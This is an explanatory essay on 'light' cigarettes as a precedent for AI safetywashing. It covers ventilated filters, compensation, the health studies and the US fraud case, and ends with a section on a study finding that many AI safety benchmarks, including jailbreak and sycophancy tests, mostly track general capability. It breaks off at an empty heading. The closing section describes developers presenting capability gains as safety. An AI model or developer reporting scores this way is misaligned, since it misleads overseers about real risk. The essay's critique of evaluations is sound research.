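# "Light" and low-tar cigarettes as a precedent for AI safetywashing

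## How "light" cigarettes scored low on tar and what smokers inhaled

Safetywashing means presenting an AI product, model or piece of research as safer, or as doing more for safety, than the evidence supports. "Light" cigarettes are a possible precedent. They scored low on a standard test and smokers bought them as the safer choice, but they turned out to be no safer than regular filter cigarettes. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what the test measured and what smokers inhaled.

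### The machine test and why officials trusted it

Tar is the particulate matter in cigarette smoke, excluding water and nicotine, and is reported in milligrams per cigarette. It contains many of the cancer-causing substances in smoke. Nicotine is the addictive part, and dependent smokers adjust how they smoke to keep up their usual intake. Because the same smoke carries both, a smoker who draws harder to get more nicotine also gets more tar.

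Filters became common in the 1950s, after studies had tied smoking to lung cancer. Filter-tipped cigarettes rose from 1.4% of US sales in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade (Cummings, Roberson et al., *Illusion of filtration*, 2023). Companies competed by advertising their tar figures, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, wanted those figures to be comparable. In March 1966 it told the major manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine yields if tests by one specified method supported the figures and if they did not claim or imply that the cigarette was less of a health hazard (restated in Federal Register, 2008). The FTC adopted the method as its official test in 1967.

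In the test, a machine takes a two-second, 35 ml puff every minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. A glass-fibre pad catches the particles, and the amount of tar or nicotine collected is the machine yield. A light cigarette is one that its maker sells as "light", "mild" or "low-tar" because that yield is small. No federal agency ever set the boundaries, but researchers commonly classify cigarettes that yield more than 14.5 mg of tar as regular, those between 6.5 and 14.5 mg as light, and those at 6.5 mg or less as ultralight.

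The Commission wanted a uniform basis for comparing brands and knew that the machine did not smoke like a person, which no test available in 1966 could do. Health officials had reason to want such a comparison, because the US Public Health Service concluded that year that the lower the tar and nicotine content of smoke, "the less harmful would be the effect". *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* (Novotny, Lum and colleagues, 2009) quotes this statement in its history of the filter. The American Cancer Society gave similar advice for years. In 1979 its president, LaSalle Leffall, suggested that smokers who could not quit could lower their lung cancer risk by switching to low-tar brands, though he added that no cigarette was safe. Rodu, a critic of the now standard account, cited this advice in a 2010 blog post to argue that the industry had not wholly invented the reputation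 of light cigarettes.

Rodu is right on that narrow point. Officials and cancer researchers trusted the measure in good faith, whatever the companies knew (a US court found in 2006 that they had committed fraud). It was sensible to reason that less tar should cause less cancer. The weak step was assuming that a lower tar yield on a smoking machine meant a lower dose for smokers.

Cigarettes rated at 15 mg of tar or less rose from 2.0% of US cigarette consumption in 1967 to 81.9% in 1998, according to *Historical Perspective and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of a 2001 National Academies report on products meant to reduce smoking's harm. In a 1980 industry-sponsored survey, 36% of people who smoked low-yield brands said their own brand did not significantly increase a person's risk of disease.

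### Ventilated filters and compensation

Manufacturers could lower the yield in several ways, including denser filters and lighter, puffed-up tobacco. Denser filters made cigarettes hard to draw on, according to Tobacco in Australia's *12.8 Construction of cigarettes and cigarette filters*. Filter ventilation avoided this problem by using tiny holes in the paper around the filter. During a puff, air drawn through the holes mixes in the filter with smoke from the burning tobacco, so a puff of the same size contains less smoke. The degree of ventilation is the share of the total air flow that enters through the wrapping paper when the holes are uncovered.

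The smoking machine leaves the filter's ventilation holes uncovered and takes the same puff however much nicotine is in the smoke. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) describes how smokers who are short of nicotine may adjust, perhaps without noticing. They take bigger or more frequent puffs, block some of the holes with their lips or fingers, or smoke more cigarettes. This is called compensation.

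The volume drawn through the tobacco is the puff volume multiplied by one minus the dilution.

| | Puff | Dilution | Drawn through the tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, unventilated cigarette | 35 ml | 0% | 35 ml |
| Machine, ventilated cigarette | 35 ml | 50% | 17.5 ml |
| Smoker, same ventilated cigarette, some holes covered | 55 ml | 25% | about 41 ml |

The smoker in the last row draws more than twice as much smoke as the machine drew from the same cigarette, and more than the machine draws from a cigarette with no ventilation. Puffing more than once a minute would widen the gap. Smoke volume is only a rough guide to tar, because the amount of tar per millilitre also varies with how hard the smoker pulls.

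Winnall and colleagues tested 24 varieties of cigarette bought in Melbourne in 2023, using both the standard machine test and a more intensive Canadian one, which takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked. Tar was 268% higher on the intensive test. On the standard test, cigarettes with more ventilation tended to yield less tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The intensive test showed no such association, although cigarettes with a shorter column of tobacco still yielded less. Few smokers block every hole on every puff, so the intensive figures don't measure what people inhale either. But they do show that a ventilated cigarette's lower yields depend on the holes staying open and the smoker puffing gently.

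### What reached the body

To find out how much smoke people take in, researchers have to measure the smokers themselves, for example by testing their blood, saliva or urine for substances called biomarkers. *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens by Smokers of Regular, Light, and Ultralight* (Hecht, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) measured three biomarkers in the urine of 175 smokers: cotinine, NNAL and 1-hydroxypyrene. The body makes cotinine from nicotine and NNAL from a lung carcinogen specific to tobacco. The third biomarker indicates exposure to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, another family of carcinogens in smoke. The biomarker figures below are averages per milligram of creatinine, which corrects for how dilute the urine is. Tar ratings were available for 149 of the smokers.

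| | Regular | Light | Ultralight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-measured tar (mg) | 16.9 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
| NNAL | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 1-hydroxypyrene | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Cotinine | 27.0 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| NNAL, divided by cigarettes per day | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.102 |

The tar rating of the ultralights was 69% below that of the regulars. Cotinine was 6% lower and NNAL 10% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error allow for a modest reduction, but not one close to 69%. As the last row shows, smokers of ultralights took in as much of the carcinogen from each cigarette as smokers of regulars did, so they seem to have compensated mainly by smoking each cigarette differently, and much less by smoking more of them.

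The sample was unusual because all the participants wanted to cut down without quitting, and 60 had heart disease. They had also chosen their own brands, and Hecht and colleagues did not know how long each person had smoked the current one. Heavily dependent smokers may compensate more than others. Still, the result fits most studies since the 1980s, which had found weak or no correlation between machine nicotine yields and what smokers absorbed. Where differences appeared, they were far smaller than the ratings implied. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society supported the study.

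In *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*, Hopkin and Evans (1984) tested whether low-tar smoke was itself milder by exposing human white blood cells to equal weights of tar from high-, middle- and low-tar brands. Tar from the British low-tar brand, which had a ventilated filter, damaged chromosomes and killed cells at about the same rate as tar from the British high-tar brand, which had no filter. Hopkin and Evans also cited four studies from 1982 and 1983 in which smokers given low-tar cigarettes, or fewer cigarettes, made up almost all of the lost nicotine. The National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *"Light" Cigarettes and Cancer Risk* likewise concludes that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes probably inhaled the same amount of toxic chemicals as before.

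### Lung cancer by tar rating

Equal exposure suggests equal disease, but only studies of disease can confirm it, and for a long time those studies found lower lung cancer risk among low-tar smokers. In 1976, the American Cancer Society reported that in a cohort of about a million people, the lung cancer death rate was 26% lower among low-tar smokers than among high-tar smokers. A 1996 review still concluded that lower tar was associated with a modest decrease in lung cancer risk, with no difference for heart disease.

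The 1976 study defined "low" as under 18 mg of tar and "high" as 26 to 36 mg. Many of its low-tar cigarettes would have counted as regular by later standards, and its high-tar cigarettes were much stronger than the ones that lights went on to replace.

The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, reviewed the evidence in Monograph 13, published in 2001. Its expert panel concluded that the evidence, including trends in deaths from smoking-related disease, showed no public health benefit from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. One reason to think so is a comparison of two American Cancer Society cohorts, followed from 1959 to 1965 and from 1982 to 1988. Average tar fell substantially between the two periods, but the relative risk of lung cancer did not fall among people of the same age and sex who had smoked the same amount for the same number of years.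 The National Academies chapter cautions that the two generations may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they smoked as teenagers.

*Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004) was a more direct test. It used the second of those cohorts, with 364,239 men and 576,535 women after exclusions. It matched the brand each smoker named on joining in 1982 to that brand's 1981 tar rating, then counted lung cancer deaths over six years. A hazard ratio of 1 means the same death rate as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

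| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very low tar, 7 mg or less | 1.17 (0.95–1.45) | 0.98 (0.80–1.21) |
| Low tar, 8–14 mg | 1.02 (0.90–1.16) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| Medium tar, 15–21 mg | 1 | 1 |
| High tar without filter, 22 mg or more | 1.44 (1.20–1.73) | 1.64 (1.26–2.15) |
| Quit at age 35 to 54 | 0.23 (0.20–0.27) | 0.26 (0.21–0.32) |

There was no detectable difference in risk between very low-tar and medium-tar cigarettes. Quitting in middle age was associated with a risk about three-quarters lower, which suggests roughly how much benefit smokers missed if they switched to lights instead.

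Harris and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Most studies of cigarette type make this adjustment, so that they compare a pack-a-day smoker of lights with a pack-a-day smoker of regulars. Critics object that if lights lead people to smoke more, the adjustment leaves out the harm from the extra cigarettes. However, heavy smokers who worry about their health may be more likely to choose lights, and a study without the adjustment would then attribute the harm from their heavier smoking to the type of cigarette. In this cohort, men who smoked very low tar brands did smoke more per day, but the results barely changed with or without the adjustment.

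The study could not measure the effect of smoking only lights from adolescence onward, because most of the smokers were too old to have smoked low-tar brands all their lives. The typical smoker was in their early fifties. Those who smoked very low tar brands had typically used them for only four or five years, and those who smoked low tar brands for seven or eight. The study had no specific funding, and two of its four authors had testified against tobacco companies in court, one of them unpaid.

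### Filter cigarettes against plain ones

The high-tar row of that table is the best evidence on the other side. Inverting its ratios shows that men who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes had about 0.69 times the lung cancer risk of men who smoked high-tar unfiltered ones. For women, the figure was about 0.61. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* (Lee, Forey and Coombs, 2012) pooled 287 studies published before 2000 and also found that risk was higher for smokers of unfiltered cigarettes and rose with tar level. Lee, Forey and Coombs all worked at P N Lee Statistics and Computing, a private firm in Surrey.

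This finding is serious evidence about plain and filter cigarettes, but it doesn't show whether light cigarettes are safer than regular ones. It compares plain cigarettes, rated at 22 mg of tar or more, with filter cigarettes rated at perhaps 15 to 21 mg. Light and regular cigarettes both have filters, and Harris and colleagues noted that nearly all the earlier studies provided little or no evidence on the difference between them, because low-tar brands had held more than a tenth of the US market for only a few years when those studies stopped collecting data. A statistical model that fits one straight line through all tar ratings will turn the difference in risk between plain and filter cigarettes into an apparent benefit for every milligram removed, including the milligrams between regular and light, where the cohort showed no benefit.

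It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to the filter. Cummings and colleagues reviewed product reports that the cigarette company Philip Morris compiled on its own and rival brands from 1960 to 1990. In every year they sampled, the filter brands contained less tobacco than the plain ones. In 1960, a Marlboro held 0.88 g and an unfiltered Lucky Strike 1.00 g. Burning less tobacco produces smaller amounts of carcinogens, with or without a filter, and the older studies did not account for this. Smokers of plain cigarettes were also more likely to have manual jobs and to have worked with asbestos, and statistical adjustment may not remove such differences entirely. A randomised trial would help. Oren, Pulvers and colleagues described their plan for a small one in *Effects of Unfiltered Cigarettes on Smoking Behavior and Toxicant Exposure* (2020), and found no earlier trial that had switched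 smokers from filtered to unfiltered cigarettes and measured their exposure.

Smokers of unfiltered, very high-tar cigarettes probably ran a higher risk, and the missing filter may or may not have been one of the reasons. Switching from a regular filter cigarette to a light one probably did not measurably reduce the risk.

### Whether ventilation made things worse

Some researchers think that ventilated filters actively caused harm. Two types of lung cancer are squamous cell carcinoma, which usually starts in the larger airways, and adenocarcinoma, which usually starts further out in the lung. In 1950 American doctors saw one adenocarcinoma for every 18 squamous cancers. By 2010 adenocarcinoma was more common, by about 1.6 to 1 in men and 2.7 to 1 in women, according to figures collected in *Protecting public health and the environment* (Everaert, Schoeters and colleagues, 2023), an article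 calling for a European ban on filters.

Filter ventilation may have contributed to the rise in lung adenocarcinoma in two ways. Smokers who inhale diluted smoke more deeply carry it to the outer lung, where adenocarcinomas arise. Ventilation also makes tobacco burn longer and at a lower temperature, which, together with changes in tobacco blends, seems to produce more of the nitrosamines that can cause this type of cancer. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design had caused the rise, but found the evidence insufficient to say which changes, and only "suggestive" for ventilation. *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (Song et al., 2017) reviewed 3,284 publications along with internal company documents. It concluded that the evidence strongly suggests ventilation contributed, and urged US regulators to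 consider banning it.

One difficulty with this explanation is that the biomarker studies show no extra exposure among smokers of ventilated brands. Song and colleagues reply that a urine test measures the total dose and cannot show where in the lung the smoke went. That is fair, but it means the central step has not been measured directly. The timing is also a problem. CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes* gives the share of cigarettes with ventilated filters as about 7% at the end of the 1960s and 94% to 100% by 1982. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the Philip Morris reports, in which none of the six popular filter brands that Cummings and colleagues followed had any ventilation in 1975, and Kool and Newport still had none in 1990. If leading brands went without ventilation for so long, it can hardly explain the early part of the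 rise, and ordinary filters or changes in the tobacco may have contributed more.

The evidence is mixed. *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk*, a small Japanese study, found that men who had smoked only filter cigarettes had a lower risk of both cancer types overall, but that those under 54 had a higher risk of adenocarcinoma. It is well established that ventilation failed to protect smokers, and it is plausible but unproven that it also gave some of them a cancer they would not otherwise have had.

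### The end of the official test

The FTC was slow to give up the test. In 1994 it asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts on the problem, and in 1997 it proposed changes to the method. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the test as it was, while public health agencies asked the Commission to wait for a broader scientific review, which became Monograph 13. In July 2008 the Commission proposed to withdraw its 1966 guidance. It received 36 comments, of which 27 were in favour and seven against. Four of the seven came from the major manufacturers. The companies argued that smokers needed a single standard, and Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would measure yields in its own way.

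The withdrawal took effect on November 26, 2008, more than 42 years after the original letter. The Commission explained that machine yields were relatively poor predictors of exposure, mainly because of compensation, and told advertisers to stop using phrases such as "per FTC Method" that implied its endorsement. The method remained in use elsewhere through the International Organization for Standardization's test, which uses the same 35 ml puff once a minute. In November 2022, a court in Rotterdam affirmed that this test underestimates what smokers of ventilated cigarettes take in.

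## What the cigarette companies knew and why a court found fraud

A company that quotes a misleading test does not commit fraud if it believes the result. Health officials trusted machine-measured tar for years, but the cigarette companies' internal papers suggest that the companies knew it was misleading. By the late 1970s, company researchers had recorded that smokers compensated for weaker smoke, and marketing staff were looking for products that would keep customers who wanted to quit.

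### Internal documents and public statements

The U.S. Department of Justice gathered many of these papers in its closing argument against the companies, the *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* (2005). The brief presents one side and quotes the most damaging lines, but those lines came from trial exhibits, and the judge accepted most of the government's account. Her main sentence on how the companies marketed light cigarettes matches the government's almost word for word.

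In the 1950s the companies openly advertised filters as protection. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) describes advertisements that promoted "miracle tip" filters and claimed 20,000 filter traps. In August 1958 Clarence Cook Little, scientific director of the industry's joint research committee, warned that promising less harm implied that cigarettes were harmful. He advised the companies to say that they made filter cigarettes only because the public wanted them. That advice may explain why they later conveyed the health message through a tar figure and a word such as "light" instead of stating it openly.

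In or around 1971, R.J. Reynolds received a report concluding that the official yields of low-tar cigarettes were much too low because smokers compensated. The company found nothing wrong with the science, but postponed publication because "adversary forces" might take the results to mean that smokers got far more tar than the official numbers indicated. Five years later, a Reynolds memorandum described a plan to sell a new brand, Limit, as the lowest-tar cigarette on the market and so offer the strongest "health reassurances" available. The company had both documents, though the people who planned Limit may never have seen the earlier report.

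The private finding that bears most directly on a public claim comes from Philip Morris. In 1975 its researcher Barbro Goodman reported on how people smoked Marlboro Lights. Both regular Marlboro smokers and Marlboro Lights smokers took larger puffs on the Lights, and the regular Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke when they switched. Packs of Marlboro Lights, meanwhile, carried the words "lowered tar & nicotine". The Lights did deliver less tar and nicotine to the smoking machine, but Goodman's evidence suggests that they did not deliver less to the people in the study.

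BATCo, the British arm of British American Tobacco, wrote in a 1978 memorandum that most habitual smokers compensate, meaning that those who switched to a weaker brand would take in more tar than its rating implied in order to get the same nicotine. BATCo shared nicotine research with its American affiliate, Brown & Williamson, and the two companies corresponded about compensation. Yet in 1998 Brown & Williamson, Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard jointly told the FTC that compensation was a "weakly documented phenomenon" and opposed a warning about it. By then, three of the four companies had seen research that supported the idea.

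Other papers concern quitting. A 1978 document from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described low-tar smokers as "potential cigarette quitters" and called their wish to quit a special problem for the industry. The same year, Brown & Williamson proposed studying how people stop smoking so it could design products to "intercept" them. In public, the companies said that marketing affected only which brand adult smokers chose and that they had no interest in discouraging anyone from quitting. Carolyn Levy, a former head of consumer research at Philip Morris, testified that while the company was making such statements, she was studying ways to deter quitting.

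The companies also replied that they had only met a demand created by health officials. In 1979, they spent about 67% of their marketing money on low-tar brands, which made up 41% of sales. Goldberg, a marketing professor, told a Senate committee that promotion had "pushed" the market for lights and that smokers had not gravitated to them naturally (Goldberg 2007). The spending is weaker evidence of deception than the memoranda, since honest companies also often spend heavily on a growing product, but it does undercut the claim that the industry merely followed its customers.

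### What the government had to prove

On September 22, 1999, the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case, *United States v. Philip Morris*, without a jury in a federal court in Washington. The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nine months. It included almost 14,000 exhibits, and 84 witnesses testified in person and 162 in writing. Kessler ruled on August 17, 2006, in an opinion of about 1,700 pages.

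The government sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO. Congress passed it in 1970 mainly to fight organised crime, but the government can also use it in civil suits, where nobody faces prison. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), RICO requires an "enterprise", which can be an informal group of companies. Each defendant must take part in the enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering, meaning at least two criminal acts of certain kinds.

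The enterprise began in 1953, when the heads of the leading companies met to plan a joint response to public concern about smoking. They agreed that none would claim to sell a less risky cigarette. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page newspaper advertisement, claiming there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies kept competing for customers, but Kessler found that they jointly deceived the public to protect their sales.

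The racketeering acts were mail and wire fraud, which each require a scheme to defraud and a mailing or electronic transmission that furthers it. The scheme here was a plan to get smokers' money through false or misleading statements. The statements had to concern something important to a reasonable buyer, and the speaker had to intend to deceive, but the mailing itself could be truthful. The appeals court counted 108 such acts in Kessler's opinion.

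The government did not have to show that any particular smoker believed the companies, because these laws punish "the scheme, not its success". Smokers who sued for money had a harder task. The plaintiffs in *Schwab v. Philip Morris* also relied on the Tobacco Institute's "potential cigarette quitters" document, but an appeals court ruled in 2008 that buyers of lights could not sue as one class because some might have chosen lights for reasons other than health. Courts across the country split on whether such class actions could proceed, according to a litigation history from HHS, the US health department.

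### From knowledge to intent

Kessler found that by the late 1960s and early 1970s the companies knew lights were unlikely to offer a health benefit. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that the industry understood compensation better than outside scientists did, and that his supervisors tried to stop the company from acknowledging it. The companies had also studied how to use compensation, because they wanted light brands that satisfied addicted smokers and still scored low enough to advertise as low tar.

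Kessler found that, besides using the misleading word "light", the companies ran large campaigns to portray lights as less harmful, made false public statements about them, and suppressed what they knew about compensation.

Intent was harder to establish, because a company intends something only through the people who act for it. Kessler sometimes wrote as though she could combine what different employees knew and treat the result as the company's intent. The appeals court doubted that theory but upheld her finding on a narrower one. If a company's research repeatedly supports a conclusion, its employees accept it in internal memoranda, and a senior executive then publicly says the opposite, a court may infer that the executive meant to deceive. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough to establish intent.

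When R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, it objected that nobody had found any individual who said something they believed to be false. The appeals court had cited one strong example. In 1971 the president of Philip Morris denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, two years after the company's research chief had given him information to the contrary. But that example does not concern light cigarettes, for which the proof of intent was extensive but mostly circumstantial.

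The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes Kessler's finding that the companies falsely promoted lights "to keep people smoking and sustain corporate revenues". The government's experts estimated that about half of low-tar smokers chose these brands because they seemed healthier and a possible step towards quitting. They found no evidence that switching made smokers more likely to quit. If some of those smokers would otherwise have quit, they lost the health benefits of quitting, which are far larger than any difference between two brands. The number who would have quit is unknown and can't be determined from surveys of why people smoke lights.

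Kessler found seven deceptions in all, and light cigarettes were only one. The companies had also:

- denied that smoking causes disease
- denied that smoking and nicotine are addictive
- denied that they controlled nicotine levels to sustain addiction
- denied that they marketed to young people
- denied that secondhand smoke causes disease
- suppressed research and documents

The judge rejected an eighth claim, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The companies sold lights as the less harmful choice during decades in which they jointly denied that any cigarette was harmful, and the findings about the enterprise rest on that whole record. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that a flattering score and a suggestive name alone amount to racketeering.

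### The companies' defences

The companies' main defence was that the government had approved the test, so "light" merely described an official measurement. Another federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2007. In *Brown v. Brown & Williamson*, it held that the labels could not be fraudulent because the cigarettes did deliver less tar when measured by the only method the government sanctioned.

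The Supreme Court addressed the issue in *Altria v. Good* in December 2008, less than three weeks after the FTC withdrew its guidance. Smokers of Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights had sued under Maine's law against unfair trade practices, and the company argued that federal law blocked the suit. The Court let it proceed by five votes to four. It reasoned that the FTC's 1966 letter covered only the figures, that the Commission had never approved the word "light", and that its failure to act against the word did not amount to approval. The Court did not decide whether the companies had deceived anyone. In 2009 the D.C. appeals court applied the same reasoning to the fraud case and held that the FTC had given no approval the companies could use to disprove intent.

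The companies also argued that using the word "light" wasn't fraud because it could reasonably be read as referring to taste. That might have been persuasive if the word had stood alone, but Kessler had found whole campaigns built around health, and the companies called these products "health reassurance" brands in their own papers.

The companies also argued that lights were like low-fat cookies, in that everyone knows consuming more of them cancels the benefit. The appeals court answered that smokers compensate largely without noticing and can do so without smoking more cigarettes, so counting cigarettes would not warn them.

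The companies also pointed out that the FTC had known from the start that no machine could predict what a given person inhales. The Justice Department replied that this confused ordinary variation between smokers with compensation. Ordinary variation makes a rating imprecise for individuals, but it need not favour one type of cigarette. Compensation raises intake from low-rated brands, so it makes the comparison between brands misleading too. The companies then argued that compensation was incomplete, so lights must do at least slightly less harm. Even if that was true, it could not justify implying a reduction as large as the ratings did.

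Finally, the companies said that their labels were literally true. The appeals court noted that a literally true statement can still be fraudulent if the speaker means it to mislead. It also found that "light" did not reliably indicate a lower machine-measured tar rating. Some lights had higher ratings than regular cigarettes of other brands from the same company, and some had the same rating as the regular version of their own brand.

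### The appeal and the limits on remedies

Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In May 2009 the appeals court upheld the finding of fraud against the manufacturers. It ordered the dismissal of the two trade organisations, which had almost ceased to exist, and set aside four parts of the remedies. The judges reviewed Kessler's factual findings only for clear error, and said at one point that they might not have reached all the same conclusions. In June 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

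The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned the terms "low tar", "light", "ultra light", "mild" and "natural", and any other express or implied health message about a brand. It required the companies to publish corrections on five subjects, including light cigarettes. The order did not apply to Liggett, a small manufacturer that had broken with the others, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the authorities.

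Although Kessler found that the companies had deceived smokers for decades, she did not order them to pay back any of the profits they had earned by doing so. The government had sought $280 billion, but during the trial the appeals court ruled that RICO allows only remedies that prevent future violations. The government then asked for a $130 billion, 25-year programme to help smokers quit, which it later reduced to $10 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. In the introduction to her opinion, reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler wrote that the same ruling kept her from considering this programme, an independent campaign to counter cigarette marketing, or fines for missing targets on youth smoking.

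### New pack colours and late corrections

The appeals court suspended Kessler's order while it considered the case, so "light" stayed on packs for almost four years after the judgment. In the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, Congress banned "light", "low", "mild" and similar terms from June 22, 2010, unless the Food and Drug Administration allowed them.

The companies replaced the banned words with colours. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold and Marlboro Ultra Lights became Marlboro Silver. Philip Morris told customers on the packs that only the packaging was changing. Smokers who had learned to rank the brands by strength could apply the same ranking to the colours, so the ban did not necessarily change what they believed about the cigarettes.

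The corrections took much longer. Kessler had wanted them to start appearing by early 2007, but the companies repeatedly contested the wording. By the time of her 2012 opinion in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), the parties had filed 25 briefs on the content. Her text for that year began by stating that a court had ruled that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public". In 2015 the appeals court struck out that phrase because it described past misconduct and did not prevent future fraud. The later versions stated that lights were as harmful as regular cigarettes, but not that the companies had lied about it.

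In August 2016 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016), whose sister organisation had joined the case, pointed out that the companies had still published no corrections after ten years. Corrective advertisements ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. Many people who bought lights in the 1970s and 1980s must have died before any of them appeared. A further order in December 2022 required signs in about 200,000 shops from October 2023 until the end of June 2025.

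### What the documents added and how they became public

The companies' internal documents help show whether they knew that lights failed to protect smokers, when they learned it and why they kept quiet, none of which laboratory tests or disease studies could establish. Goodman's report dates Philip Morris's knowledge to 1975, and the Reynolds papers give a reason for holding research back. But a memorandum records what its author believed, and the author can be wrong about the science, so proving that lights failed to protect smokers still required the health evidence.

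Outsiders saw most of these papers only because people sued. Minnesota's lawsuit, filed in 1994, led to a public depository of company documents, and BATCo kept another in Guildford, England. Kessler ordered the companies to maintain searchable websites until September 2016. They had to add documents they produced in later US cases about smoking and health, usually within 45 days, and list anything they withheld and why. Researchers have used the industry's files ever since, including Cummings and colleagues in their work on ventilation and tobacco weight.

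Kessler found that industry lawyers had directed research, arranged the destruction of documents and made baseless claims of legal privilege, so gaps in the surviving record are hard to interpret. The government stressed, for example, that an expert had found no internal paper in which a company said it was making lights because officials had asked for them. The absence of such a paper is reasonable evidence, since a company would have had little motive to destroy one that helped its defence, but it is weaker evidence than a dated memorandum.

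The government also asked Kessler to make the companies publish all the health and safety information in their files. She refused, so what they had to disclose still depended largely on what others obtained from them in lawsuits.

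## What AI companies' safety scores and outside reviews show

Light cigarettes did well on the official test while smokers went on inhaling about as much smoke as before. AI developers also use standard tests to show how safe a model is. These safety benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A benchmark would mislead in a similar way if scores rose while the risk stayed the same or grew.

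### Safety scores that follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of this problem, examined how much safety benchmarks just measure how capable a model is. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability, based on its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the benchmarks to have the same average and spread, then calculated a weighted sum of each model's results, using the weights that spread the models out most. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component. The resulting capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a very small version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56.

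Next they ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. The capabilities correlation is the agreement between the two rankings. It is 100% if they are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high adds little to what a capability test already measures. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

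| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Draws correct inferences from text written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
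| Jailbreak tests (three) | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (three) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. Scores on these benchmarks can still reflect real improvements. A more capable model that does better on TruthfulQA may really repeat fewer misconceptions, whereas people who smoked light cigarettes did not inhale much less tar. But a developer can present ordinary growth in ability as safety work, even though the same growth increases other risks. A larger model would probably score better on ETHICS and MT-Bench but also know more that could help someone build a weapon. A company that reported only those two scores would mislead readers,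 even though the scores were accurate.

Tests of calibration, which measure how well a model's stated confidence fits how often it is right, are a closer match to the tar rating. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as a very accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A model can therefore improve its Brier score without getting better at judging when it might be wrong.

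Ren and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as an example of misuse. DeepMind reported one part of BBQ as a safety metric, although that part asks questions whose answers are clear from the context. BBQ's creators included it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and it has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies use correlated metrics for public relations, but they offer no internal documents as evidence. The correlation doesn't establish intent, and DeepMind's choice could have been careless.

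With 26 models, a rank correlation weaker than about 39% is hard to tell from chance, so the jailbreak results show that more capable models were not more resistant, but only weakly suggest that they were less resistant. The models are also old. They include Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Mixtral generation, which are far less capable than current systems and had different safety training, so the individual correlations may well have changed. The method still works on newer models.

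### From a benchmark score to harm in use

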